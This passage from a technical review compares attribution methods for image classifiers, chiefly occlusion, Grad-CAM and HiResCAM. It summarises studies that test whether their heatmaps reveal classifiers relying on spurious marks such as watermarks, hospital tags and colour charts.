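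Occlusion can miss a feature that matches the fill value, just as DeepLIFT can miss one that matches its baseline. Covering a black tag with black changes nothing, so windows that lie inside the tag give it no attribution. The fill can also add new evidence. In decoy MNIST, a grey fill could match the shade that accompanies a different digit, so the drop would measure the effect of replacing one false clue with another. On the black background around the digit, a grey square might look like part of a pen stroke.

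Even a fill with no such meaning makes the image unlike anything in the training data. Valois and colleagues point out that a drop could then come from either the loss of the covered content or the strangeness of the image. Jain and colleagues, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), call the resulting distortion missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50 recognised the original photographs but assigned the masked versions to plausible wrong classes.

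This bias can pull an overlap score towards chance. Suppose an irrelevant region fills 10% of an image, and a classifier relies on nothing else. If the fill had no effect of its own, covering any part of the region would lower the logit by 5 and covering anything else would change nothing, so the overlap score would be 1. If the fill also lowers the logit by 0.5 wherever it appears, the score becomes (10 × 5.5) ÷ (10 × 5.5 + 90 × 0.5), or 0.55. Real artefacts are unlikely to be this uniform, and a fill that looks especially strange in one place could create a false alarm there.

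A more natural fill can reduce the problem. Uchiyama and colleagues sample the replacement pixels from a normal distribution whose mean and variance they estimate from patches around the window. When they tested their fast version of occlusion on one network, 76.3% of maps peaked near the person performing the action with this fill, compared with 54.7% with a constant fill. This is indirect evidence, because the network may also use the scene around the person.

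Local sampling can fail on large irrelevant regions. If the window lies inside a colour chart, the surrounding patches are also part of the chart, so the fill resembles what it replaces and the middle of the chart may stay dark in the occlusion map. An auditor who has a mask of the whole region should therefore take the fill from outside it.

Fine-tuning the classifier on images with missing patches, as Hesse and colleagues do, also makes the filled images less different from its training data. But it changes the model, so the resulting map may not describe the original classifier.

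A vision transformer represents each square of an image as a list of numbers, called a token. Each token has a position attached, so the network can process an image with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues therefore remove the tokens for the covered area instead of painting over its pixels. In the examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, transformers still classified the photographs correctly without the tokens for the masked areas.

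A transformer that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 image tokens, so removing them one at a time takes 196 passes. Removing tokens avoids choosing a fill value, but the window still has to follow the token grid, and a small tag may share its square with relevant pixels. Removing one token at a time also misses redundant features. Unless the transformer was trained on incomplete sets of tokens, an image with a large gap may still be unlike its training inputs.

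Nagarajan and colleagues used the average colour as the fill for both of their networks, including the transformer, so that colour replaced much of the picture in their weak contexts. Some of the apparent benefit of the distractors in those contexts may come from the fill. Repeating the transformer experiment with missing tokens would help to separate the effect of the fill from that of the distractors.

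## Grad-CAM and why it can highlight unused areas

Grad-CAM needs far fewer passes through the network than occlusion, and its maps are less noisy than saliency maps, because it works on a late layer where about 200 cells cover the whole image. Using this layer also makes its maps coarse, and for some networks they highlight areas that cannot affect the output.

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map for class *c* in six steps:

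1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit *S_c* with respect to every cell of those feature maps.
3. Average the gradient over all the cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero (a ReLU).
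6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If *A_ijk* is the activation of feature map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and each map has *Z* cells, steps 3 to 5 are

*α_k* = (1 ÷ *Z*) Σ ∂*S_c* ÷ ∂*A_ijk*

*L_ij* = ReLU(Σ *α_k* · *A_ijk*)

where the first sum runs over the cells and the second over the feature maps.

The ReLU keeps only the areas that support the class. Without it, the error in locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, because negative values often belong to other objects. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class, but an auditor could make a second map using a version described by Selvaraju and colleagues, which reverses the sign of the gradients to show the areas that count against the class.

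The last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the image. Grad-CAM's map is normally enlarged with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells' values. A single bright cell then becomes a blurred spot 32 pixels wide, with only 56% of its attribution inside the cell's own square.

This blurring moves attribution across the edge of a mask. If a bright cell lies just inside the mask, with one side along the edge, an eighth of its attribution ends up outside. A bright cell just outside the mask puts the same share inside, which could look like slight reliance on the irrelevant region. If an 8 by 8 pixel tag lies in the middle of the only bright cell, blurring lowers its overlap score from 0.25 to 0.19. Many newer networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, whose cells have four times the area.

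### One weight for the whole feature map

Step 3 causes a more serious problem, because averaging the gradient discards where the network used a feature. For example, suppose a feature map has two cells, the first over a mole and the second over a colour chart. Both have an activation of 1, but the logit depends only on the first.

| | Mole | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | 0 |
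| Activation × average gradient (Grad-CAM) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation × the cell's own gradient (HiResCAM) | 1 | 0 |

Changing the chart's activation would not change the logit, yet Grad-CAM gives the chart half of the attribution. Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM miss areas the classifier uses. If the gradients were 1 and −3, the average would be −1 and the ReLU would set the whole map to zero, although the first cell raises the logit.

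Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, the cell-by-cell multiplication in the last row. They proved that it is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit of such a network is a constant plus the sum of *w_ijk* · *A_ijk*, with a separate weight *w_ijk* for every cell of every feature map. The gradient of the logit with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so HiResCAM's values, before any ReLU, add up to the logit minus the constant. The proof does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers.

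Many common networks do not have this problem at their last convolutional layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each feature map over all its cells before the final layer, so every cell of a map has the same gradient. Averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, therefore changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps for these networks. The two methods' heatmaps differ in networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position.

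Draelos and Carin therefore removed the averaging from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare the two methods. They report that Grad-CAM's maps always differed from the locations the networks used, but they defined those locations with HiResCAM's formula, so the result follows from the proof. Their comparison of how the maps look is more informative. Crowd workers examined 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area larger more often than HiResCAM's. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's area larger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's larger 14% of the time.

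Bigger maps can make a sound classifier look faulty. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Bigger maps can also hide a classifier's use of the background. In a photograph labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the picture.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

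Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on networks in which part of the image provably cannot affect the output. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network that has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero. All the other weights and the filter values are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*. If *V* is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell is at least

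((*V* − 20) ÷ √*V*) × √(*h′w′* ÷ 16π) × (*τ*² ÷ *hw*) × ‖*m*‖

where the feature maps have *h* by *w* cells before pooling and *h′* by *w′* after it, and ‖*m*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the cell. The bound is positive for any patch that is not entirely black, and it does not depend on whether the patch is in the used or the unused half.

This happens because each filter has one weight, which comes from the upper half but applies to the whole feature map. With random weights, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore describes the average over many random networks, and any one of them may leave a given unused cell dark. It also covers only untrained networks with one linear layer.

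Taimeskhanov and colleagues then trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed its last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero the weights connecting the lowest nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. Cells in the top five rows respond to pixels well below their own squares, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The correct label ranked first for 66.5% of the validation images and in the top five for 87.0%, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

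They made two sets of 100 test images, with one image per class from the same 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw two animals of the same kind, one on top of the other, then cropped each picture so that one animal was mostly in the unused strip.

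Their measure is the square root of the sum of squared attributions in the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score 0. They also tested several Grad-CAM variants. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight each feature map by measuring changes in the output instead of using gradients. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the feature maps, regardless of class.

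| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so the problem comes from using one weight for a whole feature map, not from the gradients themselves.

A uniform map would score 49 (the square root of 0.24, times 100), so Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 does not mean that 22.7% of its attribution fell in the strip. If a map had one even level inside the strip and another outside it, a score of 22.7 would correspond to an overlap score of about 0.12, half the strip's share of the image. Grad-CAM therefore probably put less attribution in the strip than chance would, but still much more than zero. The amount varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX.

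These images are a demanding test because a feature that responds to the animal in the used area will usually respond to the second animal too. A colour chart shares fewer features with a mole, so it may receive less false attribution. But Grad-CAM could still give high attribution to a second, unused copy of a feature the classifier relies on elsewhere in the image.

HiResCAM scored zero by construction, since the gradient is zero in every disconnected cell. But its maps were also blank below row 88, which is 61% of the image, even though pixels down to row 170 could affect the output. HiResCAM correctly identifies the cells that the later layers use, but not all the pixels that those cells respond to. Grad-CAM has the same limitation, even in a ResNet, where the averaging does no harm. A tag could influence a cell some distance away, and the map would then highlight that cell's square instead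 of the tag.

The experiment shows that the failure persists after training in one realistic network, but not how often it occurs in ordinary classifiers, which seldom have a whole block of weights set to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave networks like ResNet to future work, though Draelos and Carin's proof already rules out this particular error for the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. HiResCAM would be an easy replacement elsewhere, but few people seem to have adopted it. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, counted 31,032 citations for Grad-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM in July 2025.

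### Telling classes apart

Grad-CAM remains popular partly because its maps differ clearly between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for each class highlights the right animal. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers maps of images with two objects and asked which object each map was for. With Guided Backpropagation, the workers answered correctly 44.44% of the time. When the researchers multiplied those maps by Grad-CAM's, the figure rose to 61.23%. For the skin images, Grad-CAM can therefore help check whether a chart supports "benign" in particular.

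The maps can also reveal a real shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then included more male nurses and female doctors in the training set while keeping its size the same. After retraining, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes. The improvement suggests that the original maps identified a real problem, although a more balanced training set might have helped regardless of what the maps showed.

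Grad-CAM maps have little pixel noise because the gradient stops at a late layer and doesn't pass through the many earlier layers that make saliency maps noisy.

Despite these advantages, Grad-CAM maps agree only weakly with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 images, their rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means identical rankings. That was better than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, but it still allows large disagreements about any one region. Occlusion has its own errors, so some of the disagreement may not come from errors in Grad-CAM.

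A bright area is also weak evidence that the classifier strongly supports a class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still located the dog, which they present as a sign of robustness. But software usually rescales each map to a maximum of 1, so the map for a class with almost no probability can look as convincing as any other.

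### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps for a "tiger cat" became progressively worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, even though earlier layers have a finer grid, which could help with small tags. They attribute the decline to early layers responding only to local details. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the feature maps' dimensions changed.

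Averaging the gradient probably contributes to this decline. A network may use an edge detector's response in one place and ignore it in another, but Grad-CAM gives it the same weight in both places. Even in a ResNet, the gradients at an earlier layer generally differ from cell to cell, so Grad-CAM no longer matches HiResCAM there.

LayerCAM, another variant, keeps each cell's own gradient if it is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. In the two-cell example, it gives the correct values of 1 and 0. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods. They note that LayerCAM recovers fine detail from earlier layers, but warn that high-resolution maps can amplify noise if their link to the class is weak.

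When someone uses Grad-CAM to check whether a classifier relies on a small irrelevant region, the choice of layer therefore affects both the resolution and accuracy of the map. Choosing the layer whose map looks best is risky, because a map that neatly covers the object may hide the classifier's use of the background.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps at their late layers, so users of Grad-CAM arrange the image tokens in a grid and treat each number in a token as a feature map. ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14 image tokens, the same grid as VGG-16. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the image tokens. Only the class token goes on to the final layer, so the image tokens at the end of the network have no gradient, and a Grad-CAM map made there can be almost blank. Nishankar and colleagues therefore take their maps from the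 input to the last transformer block.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found that a single ViT-B/16 allows well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM, depending on the layer, the place within the layer and how gradients are converted into weights. In a photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog and others its surroundings. Of the 175 papers they examined that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Readers of such papers often cannot tell which version produced the map.

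Attention also makes it less certain that a highlighted token describes its own part of the image, because at every layer a token can take in information from any other token. Information about a hospital tag can therefore move to a token in the middle of the X-ray, and the map would then highlight the middle. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that good Grad-CAM maps of a transformer were rare and that the best layer varied from image to image.

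Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell on the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The objects covered 18% of the image on average, so a random map would score 0.18.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Grad-CAM did about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, but its maps for ViT-B/16 were much less stable. Their average sensitivity to small image changes was 1.94, compared with 0.27 for ResNet-50. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, Grad-CAM located the object only slightly better than chance. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the attention spreading information evenly over the grid. A correct map of a network that uses the background would also score low, because the scoring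 is based on the assumption that the networks rely on the object.

Deletion tests do not need that assumption. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.492 for Grad-CAM on a small transformer, where lower is better and a random map scores 0.480. Attention rollout, which traces the attention weights through all the layers, scored 0.221 on the same model. The transformer may not be the cause of Grad-CAM's poor score, though, because Grad-CAM scored no better on the study's convolutional networks, between 0.495 and 0.525.

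Some transformers average their image tokens before a linear final layer instead of using a class token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the original class activation mapping, which takes its weights from that final layer, works on these models without modification. The method computes each token's contribution to the logit exactly, as it does for each cell in a ResNet, but attention may have moved the evidence into that token from another part of the image.

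## Tests in which the region the model uses is known

To tell whether a map has missed a shortcut or raised a false alarm, researchers need to know what the classifier uses. Several groups have trained or altered classifiers so that this is at least partly known. Zhou and colleagues tested for misses by making an inserted mark the only way to predict the label. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested for false alarms with networks in which parts of the image could not affect the output. Adebayo and colleagues compared classifiers that relied on a mark with classifiers that did not, as did Clark and colleagues.

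Other evidence is less direct. One chest X-ray study scored maps against radiologists' outlines of disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared maps from several models over a whole dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) trained a second network to detect from a model's maps whether that model relied on shortcuts.

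| Study | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chest X-ray comparison | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Achara and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clark and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Cardozo and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

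None of these studies covers all four methods. Only the chest X-ray comparison, which has the weakest ground truth, includes DeepLIFT. The last two studies in the table tested none of the four, but both included Integrated Gradients, which is closely related to DeepLIFT.

### A mark that alone predicts the label

A classifier will not necessarily use a mark added to one class of images. An earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the only correct region to highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on those images was also highly accurate when it could rely only on the animals, so a map that highlighted a dog might have correctly shown what the classifier used.

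They avoided this problem by making the original labels useless. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and set up tasks with two easily confused species, such as two kinds of tern. Each photograph kept its label with probability one half and otherwise received the other species' label. They then altered every photograph that now had the positive label. The five kinds of alteration were a small watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels.

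After this reassignment, nothing about the bird predicts the label. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of labelling at least *k* of *N* test images correctly is

P = Σ C(*N*, *n*) · 0.5^*N*, summed over *n* from *k* to *N*

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* images from *N*. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Any classifier that accurate must be using the alteration.

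They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random kind of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured Attr% for saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the effects of hiding segments of the image, and SHAP here means a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values.

None of the five methods consistently came close to the correct score of 1. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. That is only 1.7 times chance, and the other 31% of the attribution fell on parts of the image that could not have helped. Saliency and Grad-CAM did worse. Grad-CAM likely did worse because its grid is coarse and each cell responds to pixels well outside its own square. Its averaging of gradients cannot be the cause, because it does no harm at the last layer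 of a ResNet.

The methods often highlighted a watermark when it was present but missed the empty space when it was absent. The researchers suggest that the networks learned to look for the watermark and to choose the other class by default. Methods that hide parts of the image, such as occlusion, can remove a watermark but cannot easily create one, so they have little chance of showing that an absence mattered. If a skin classifier calls a mole malignant partly because there is no colour chart beside it, an occlusion map will probably not show this.

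Attribution also mostly failed to track reliance during training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so Attr% should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks, while other combinations of method and alteration showed weak or noisy trends. Making the alteration more visible, for example by enlarging the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels, also did not consistently raise Attr%, except for SHAP on watermarks.

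In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the bird carry some information. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 0.5, a classifier that sees only the bird can be right at most a share *r* of the time. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information and 1 with the alteration. The alteration's Shapley value is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds to the bird:

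½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − accuracy with the bird alone)] ≥ ½ (1.5 − *r*)

The bird and the alteration together add 0.5 to the accuracy, so the alteration's share of the credit is at least 1.5 − *r*. With *r* = 0.7, for example, it should get at least 80%.

They trained 120 networks with values of *r* from 0.5 to 1. For watermarks, saliency roughly followed the predicted range, but only on images that contained the watermark. SHAP's attribution to the watermark also fell as *r* rose. For the other alterations, no method showed the expected trend. These results are weaker evidence than the experiment with random labels, because the formula divides up a classifier's accuracy over many images, whereas a map divides up its score for a single image.

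Even with random labels, a correct map might not reach an Attr% of 1. A network can memorise some of its training photographs, and features of the birds could then change a logit without changing the predicted label. Zhou and colleagues consider this effect small because it can account for at most 5% of the predictions. But that limit applies to the predicted labels, and the maps explain logits, so a map that scores 0.9 could still be correct. A score near chance would be much harder to explain this way.

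They recommend that, before relying on a map, developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. This is practical when developers suspect that a model uses a colour chart or hospital tag, although a method that detects one kind of mark may still miss another.

### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

A more realistic test covered three of the four methods and used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a support device. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and three others drew their own outlines as a human benchmark.

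The researchers compared these outlines with maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and occlusion. They used a threshold to turn each map into a highlighted area, then measured its intersection over union with the outline. They also measured the hit rate, the share of maps whose highest-valued pixel lay inside the outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it fell short of the human benchmark by an average of 24% on intersection over union and 29% on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its intersection over union was 76% lower. Grad-CAM did better on large findings and worse on elongated or irregular ones, as expected from its coarse grid. In a DenseNet, each cell of the last layer covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a map highlighted exactly the cells that a straight tube 4 pixels wide ran through, its intersection over union would be about 0.125.

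The results for support devices show how hard such scores are to interpret. The network had an AUROC of 0.969 for detecting the devices, so it would score a random image with a device above a random image without one 96.9% of the time. But the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place.

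A radiologist's outline shows where a finding is, but the classifier may get its evidence from somewhere else. Achara and colleagues cite studies of X-ray classifiers that used chest drains as shortcuts. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it, a correct map would highlight the drain and score badly against an outline of the lung, while a map that missed the drain could score well. The paper reporting the comparison acknowledges that either the network or the method could be responsible for a poor score. That Grad-CAM scored higher than DeepLIFT and occlusion is therefore evidence that its maps look more like radiologists' outlines, but only weak evidence that it is better at finding shortcuts.

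### Comparing maps over a whole dataset

A shortcut may be hard to see in any one map but show up in the average over many images. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to look for such patterns. It uses three networks: the one being audited, a reference network trained on more balanced data, and a network trained to recognise a suspected attribute such as sex.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by mean attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test images to get one ranking per network. It then uses regression to remove from the audited and attribute networks' rankings whatever the reference network's ranking explains, and correlates what is left. A high correlation suggests that the audited network uses the same regions as the attribute network, beyond what the task requires.

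One test used photographs of faces labelled by hair colour. The training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 images of each of the other two combinations. With Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.96, and it fell below zero as the rare combinations increased to 40% of the training set. On chest X-rays with a similar imbalance between men and women, the correlation started at about 0.9 and fell towards zero.

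The researchers also used the results to alter the network, reducing the influence of regions associated with gender and increasing that of regions associated with the task. For the ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour rose from 21% to 75%. Shuffled versions of the same map left accuracy at 21% on average. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM had located a shortcut, because using the map to alter the network changed its errors in the expected way. On chest X-rays, one network improved only from 26% to 30%, and a second got slightly worse.

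OSCAR needs someone to suspect the attribute and label it. It also assumes that images are aligned, so that each region contains the same part of the face or body every time. A colour chart that appears in a different place in each skin photograph would fall in many different regions, and the median rank of any one region could be low.

### Photographs that cannot affect the output

False alarms are easiest to prove when a region has no connection to the output. Rao and colleagues arranged ImageNet photographs in 2 by 2 grids. They passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers of VGG-19 or ResNet-152 and gave each its own classification head, which turns feature maps into class scores. The head for the top left photograph receives nothing from the other three, so any positive attribution to them is a false alarm.

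The top-left and bottom-right photographs came from the same class, and the other two came from two other classes. This tests whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class, even if the network doesn't use it. Each method produced 2,000 maps, and each map's score was the share of its positive attribution that fell on the connected photograph. A random map would score 0.25.

Saliency was almost perfect, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. It can still assign a little importance to disconnected pixels near the border, because the researchers used 16-pixel windows with a stride of 8, so a window can extend 8 pixels into the neighbouring photograph. DeepLIFT was not in the study but would also pass, because its multipliers are zero where there is no connection.

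Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because of the same averaging that caused its false alarms on the network that could not use the bottom of the image. If it highlighted the two photographs equally and left the others dark, it would score 0.5. LayerCAM did not have this problem.

The test is somewhat harsh on Grad-CAM for ResNets. The averaging is normally harmless because a ResNet treats all cells equally, but the separate heads remove that equal treatment. The result applies more directly to networks such as VGG.

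This test is easy for saliency to pass because the gradient is zero in any region with no path to the output. A colour chart in a real photograph always has such a path, even if the classifier has learned to ignore the chart. In BlockMNIST, where the unused block was connected to the output, saliency highlighted the block.

Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, in which all four photographs could affect the output. This time, the photographs came from four different classes. Pixel-level gradient maps were noisy, and positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the attribution outside it might have been correct. In one grid, two photographs showed different breeds of dog, and covering parts of one dog affected the score for the other breed.

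The comparison also depends on the layer at which each method is applied. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while saliency explains the whole network. When the researchers applied gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to the last convolutional layer, both located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, heavily blurring the pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps also made them at least as good as Grad-CAM's on the ordinary grids. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in such tests therefore comes from using a late layer and a smooth map.

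Blurring did not help every method on every network. It helped gradient times input on VGG-19 but not on a version with batch normalisation, which centres and rescales the values between layers. The researchers suggest that centring randomises the signs of the contributions, so blurring no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Tags that a normal model did not use

A more realistic test of false alarms compares two classifiers on the same images, one that relies on a mark in them and one that does not. Adebayo and colleagues did this with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images. They confirmed each model's reliance with the spurious score.

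They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the mark. For the tag, gradient saliency scored as follows:

| Structural similarity to the ideal map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relied on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

On X-rays, the reliant model scored only 0.09 higher. On the dog photographs, it scored lower, by several times the reported standard errors. Someone who judged the dog-photograph models by how strongly the map showed the tag would have picked the wrong one as reliant.

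Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity for both reliant models (0.76 to 0.88) and normal ones (0.61 to 0.81). Its high similarity for normal models made it the most prone to false alarms by this measure. However, its similarity was higher for the reliant model than for the normal one on all three tasks, by 0.07 to 0.20, which is surprising because it failed the randomisation checks.

The similarity measure gives high scores even to poor maps. Cardozo and colleagues showed this with artificial maps for images of simple shapes, where an ideal map scored 1.000 and a map of pure random noise scored 0.965. The difference between the two models' scores is more informative, and for saliency it was small or in the wrong direction.

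The background blur was harder to detect. Saliency maps of models that relied on it scored 0.21 on hands, 0.13 on knees and 0.29 on dogs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested struggle with signals that people cannot easily see. But the scores for the blur and the tag are not strictly comparable. The ideal map for the blur covers most of the background, so a map of scattered dots would not look much like it even if every dot were in the right place.

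They also examined images without the tag, which is the situation of an auditor who suspects nothing yet. Saliency maps of the reliant and normal models resembled each other only weakly, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42. This difference would not give the auditor a useful warning, because two normal models trained from different random starting points could differ as much, and the auditor would have no reason to connect the difference with a tag that is not in the picture.

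The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers using different explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad produced the only attribution maps. TCAV, another method in the study, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images.

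| Median rating | Normal model, not warned | Reliant model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who had TCAV and a warning gave the reliant model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the other explanations are ineffective in practice. However, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, with or without a warning, while those who saw only predictions did not. The maps seem to have made people slightly more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject a faulty model.

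### Watermarks with and without information about the class

In examples of shortcuts, a feature such as a watermark is usually both informative about the class and visually prominent. Clark and colleagues separated these two properties by making three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks.

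They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random starting points for each of five ways of splitting the data. The AUROC figures show which networks learned the shortcut:

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

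The confounded networks lost much of their accuracy when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The balanced networks performed equally well on all three test sets, so they had not learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

The researchers then made maps of every test image with and without a watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deconvolution, an older variant of saliency. The watermark's area received about as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image when the watermark was absent. Adding the watermark roughly doubled this, whichever data the network had been trained on.

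Whether the image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced dataset explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between those networks was in the expected direction for all five methods and was highly statistically significant, but it was far too small to tell from a single map whether a network had learned the shortcut.

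The first of these percentages is not a problem in itself, because even a perfect method should highlight a watermark only when there is one, at least for a network that detects its presence. The small difference between confounded and balanced networks is more serious, since only the confounded ones used the watermark as evidence about the class. Some attribution to the watermark in the balanced networks could still be correct if they used it as a suppressor, to subtract it from the animal underneath.

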